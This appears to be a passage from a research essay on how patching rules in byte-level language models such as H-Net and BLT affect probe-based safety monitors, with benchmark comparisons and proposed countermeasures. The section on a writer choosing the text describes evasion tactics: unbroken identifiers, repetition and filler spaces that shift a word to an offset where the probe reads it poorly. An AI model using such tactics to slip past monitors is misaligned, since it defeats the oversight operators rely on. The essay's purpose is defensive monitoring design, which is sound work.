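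The two H-Nets differ in more than their random starting weights. Neitemeier and colleagues used German, code and maths as well as English, seven encoder layers instead of four, and a much stronger ratio loss. They repeated one experiment with 25 random starts, but only on a small synthetic task, so it is unclear how closely two H-Nets with identical settings would agree.

Router designs are also still changing. *Scratchpad Patching* replaces H-Net's cosine comparison with a small two-layer network, which was slightly more stable in its experiments. It also reports that smoothing improves prediction but makes the model slower to reach its target patch length. Any such change could move the boundaries when developers train the next version.

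Retraining can change the vectors even when the boundaries are fixed, so the operator still has to test the probe again, and probably refit it, as with an ordinary token model. The advantage of strides is that the labels stay valid, because the operator still knows which bytes belong to which vector.

### When someone chooses the text

Under each of the other rules, a writer can lengthen the gap between readings. The space rule starts no patch inside an unbroken run of letters and digits, so "deleteAllFiles" is one patch, while "delete_all_files" is split at the underscores. The rule also places no boundaries in a long row of dashes after the first few bytes. Repeating a passage has a similar effect under entropy patching.

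Learned routers can respond to repetition in the same way. When Neitemeier and colleagues gave SOMBRERO the digits 1 to 9 repeatedly, it soon stopped placing boundaries inside the repetition, but it placed one where a digit was missing. It treated the alphabet similarly. A monitor may therefore still get a reading when something new appears in a repetitive passage. But these are single examples, and nobody chose them to defeat a monitor.

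With fixed patches, a writer cannot change the distance between boundaries but can choose where they split a word. If a probe detects "delete" less well at one of the four offsets, the writer can move the word there by adding at most three spaces. An operator could check four copies of the text, with zero to three filler bytes in front, and use the highest score. Yu and colleagues ran MegaByte twice with shifted patches, though they did so to improve its predictions. Checking four copies would take about four times as much computation, and three of them would produce vectors that the model did not use when it wrote its answer. Using the highest of four scores would also cause more false alarms unless the operator raised the threshold.

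### What strides cost in prediction

Fixed boundaries make the model worse at its main task. Hwang and colleagues trained three versions of H-Net on the same data with almost the same computation per byte, and measured accuracy as the average over seven benchmarks.

| Boundaries | Bytes per patch | Parameters | Bits per byte | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every six bytes | 6.0 | 850 million | 0.780 | 51.6% |
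| At spaces | 6.0 | 850 million | 0.755 | 53.4% |
| Learned | 4.8 | 680 million | 0.755 | 53.6% |

The accuracy lost with fixed patches varies by task. On LAMBADA, which tests prediction of the last word of a passage, the strided model scored 43.2%, compared with 46.7% for patches split at spaces and 46.2% for learned boundaries. On HellaSwag, the three models scored within 1.2 points of each other.

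A difference of 0.025 bits per byte is about 3%. The larger one-stage H-Net used 67% more computation per byte than the smaller one, and its score improved by 0.027 bits per byte. If a strided model benefits from extra computation at the same rate, developers would need roughly 60% more to make up for the fixed strides.

The rest of the network also matters, and fixed strides in a good architecture can beat word boundaries in a weaker one. The strided H-Net did better than Hwang and colleagues' version of the original SpaceByte, which puts its boundaries at spaces and scored 0.791 and 49.4%.

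Neitemeier and colleagues found a much larger loss when they put a boundary at every fifth byte. The scores are in bits per byte.

| Boundaries | English | German | Code | Maths | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every five bytes | 1.007 | 1.017 | 0.552 | 0.596 | 0.889 |
| Learned (H-Net) | 0.778 | 0.746 | 0.373 | 0.413 | 0.670 |

Overall, fixed strides made the score 33% worse, ten times the effect in the other experiment. The mix of data can't be the main reason, because the score is 29% worse even on English. Patch length can't be the main reason either, because shorter patches should have made strides less harmful.

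How the computation is divided between the networks doesn't explain much either. Judging by the number and width of the layers, the encoder and decoder do roughly a quarter of the computation per byte in Hwang and colleagues' strided model and about a fifth in Neitemeier and colleagues' model.

The two models may form their patch vectors differently, though. Hwang and colleagues describe their strided version as pooling every six positions, while Neitemeier and colleagues say only that every fifth byte is a boundary. If the Neitemeier model keeps a single encoder vector per patch, as H-Net normally does, its encoder has to store everything the main network needs in vectors at arbitrary points within words.

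Even so, the 0.22 bits per byte lost with strides here is suspiciously large. In Hwang and colleagues' experiments, a model with no coarse stream at all was only 0.09 bits per byte worse than H-Net. The strided baseline may have learned to make little use of its main network, in which case its training would be partly to blame, along with strides. Neitemeier and colleagues were studying learned boundaries and had little reason to tune this baseline.

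Other comparisons also make it fairly safe to say that fixed strides worsen prediction. In Dauncey and Wattenhofer's smaller models, evenly spaced boundaries scored 6% to 8% worse than boundaries trained by reinforcement learning, though slightly better than H-Net's method. Pagnoni and colleagues found that spaces, a tokenizer's boundaries and entropy patching all did better in BLT than strides of four and six. A loss of 3% to 8% seems more reasonable to expect than 33%, but nobody has measured it in a model as large as the ones companies deploy.

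### Space-based patches with a length limit

The space rule keeps several advantages of strides while giving up much less predictive performance. An auditor can work out its boundaries from the text alone, retraining doesn't move them, and as Pagnoni and colleagues note, words get the same patches in different sequences. On English, a model using the space rule predicts as well as one with learned boundaries. At the larger size Hwang and colleagues tested, its average accuracy was 57.1%, against 56.2% for the one-stage H-Net. On code, it scored 0.3163 bits per byte, against 0.3161 for the two-stage H-Net.

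The space rule did less well in other comparisons. On a Chinese test of identifying what a pronoun refers to, it scored 62.9%, compared with 66.3% for the two-stage H-Net. In an early test of 8-billion-parameter BLT models, it averaged 63.0% on four benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for entropy patching.

The space rule has no maximum patch length, but developers could add one. The combined rule would start a new patch after a space-like byte or once the current patch reaches a set length, whichever comes first. It uses only earlier bytes, so it also works while the model is writing.

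This length limit counts from the last boundary, which avoids the main problem with strides. With a limit of four bytes, "do not delete" becomes "do ", "not ", "dele" and "te". An extra space at the beginning can affect only the first patches, because the count restarts after each word.

Such a limit would also be cheap. In the earlier benchmark with independent boundaries, a limit of 18 bytes reduces the average patch from 6 bytes to

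6 × (1 − 0.038) = 5.8 bytes,

so the main network runs about 4% more often. In ordinary English the increase would probably be smaller, since few words are that long. Entropy-based and learned patches could have the same limit, and BLT's released code already includes a setting for it.

Developers should train the model with the limit in place, because boundaries in unfamiliar places can make predictions worse. The limit guarantees that a reading takes place, but not that the reading is informative. In H-Net, for example, the vector at a forced boundary contains whatever the encoder has retained at that byte, and the encoder has learned to produce its summaries at other positions.

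### Recomputing the boundaries

An operator who keeps learned patches can still locate them exactly. With fixed weights, H-Net's boundaries depend only on the text, so an auditor can recover them by running the encoder and router without the main network or decoder. By a rough parameter count, this takes about an eighth of the computation needed to run the whole smaller model.

During normal use, the model computes its patch boundaries anyway, so the monitor can record them and report any patch longer than, say, 30 bytes. The operator could then send that passage to an ordinary text classifier or check it with a probe on the byte-level vectors. Keeping the record is safer than recomputing the boundaries later, because rounding differences between hardware could move a score very close to 0.5 across the cut-off, and the changed boundary could affect later vectors.

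An operator with access to a model's internal vectors will usually have access to its patch boundaries too. Access to the boundaries makes variable patches predictable enough for an audit, which reduces the value of fixing the boundaries, though it doesn't shorten the gaps between monitoring points.

### Reading the decoder as well

The byte-level path remains open under every boundary rule, including fixed patches, so a monitor meant to cover it also has to read the decoder's input, where that path joins the coarse stream.

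The decoder has a vector for every byte, so readings taken there can be at most one byte apart, whatever the patching rule. An operator who wants regular readings therefore doesn't need regular patches.

A simple probe can read every byte with little extra compute. In Hwang and colleagues' models, each decoder vector has 1,024 numbers. A weighted sum of them takes about 2,000 operations, while the smaller H-Net uses about 430 million per byte, so the probe adds around 0.0005%. Storing all the vectors would require more storage, and a much larger probe would need more compute.

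The decoder's vectors may be harder to interpret, however, because they help choose the next letter, which could obscure a more general property such as whether a request is harmful. The operator might also need a probe at the decoder's last layer to catch results that the decoder computes.

A monitor could sensibly use one probe several layers into the main network, where the meaning of a passage is probably easiest to read, and others on the decoder to cover the gaps and the byte-level path. It is not yet known whether the decoder probes would find anything that the coarse probe misses, but testing this would not require a new kind of model. *Scratchpad Patching* already covers fixed patches of 2, 4, 8 and 16 bytes, space-based patches, entropy patches and learned patches in a single set-up. Researchers could fit the same probes at the same points in each model, test them on shifted, repeated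 and unspaced text, and compare how often each probe misses the content it was trained to find.
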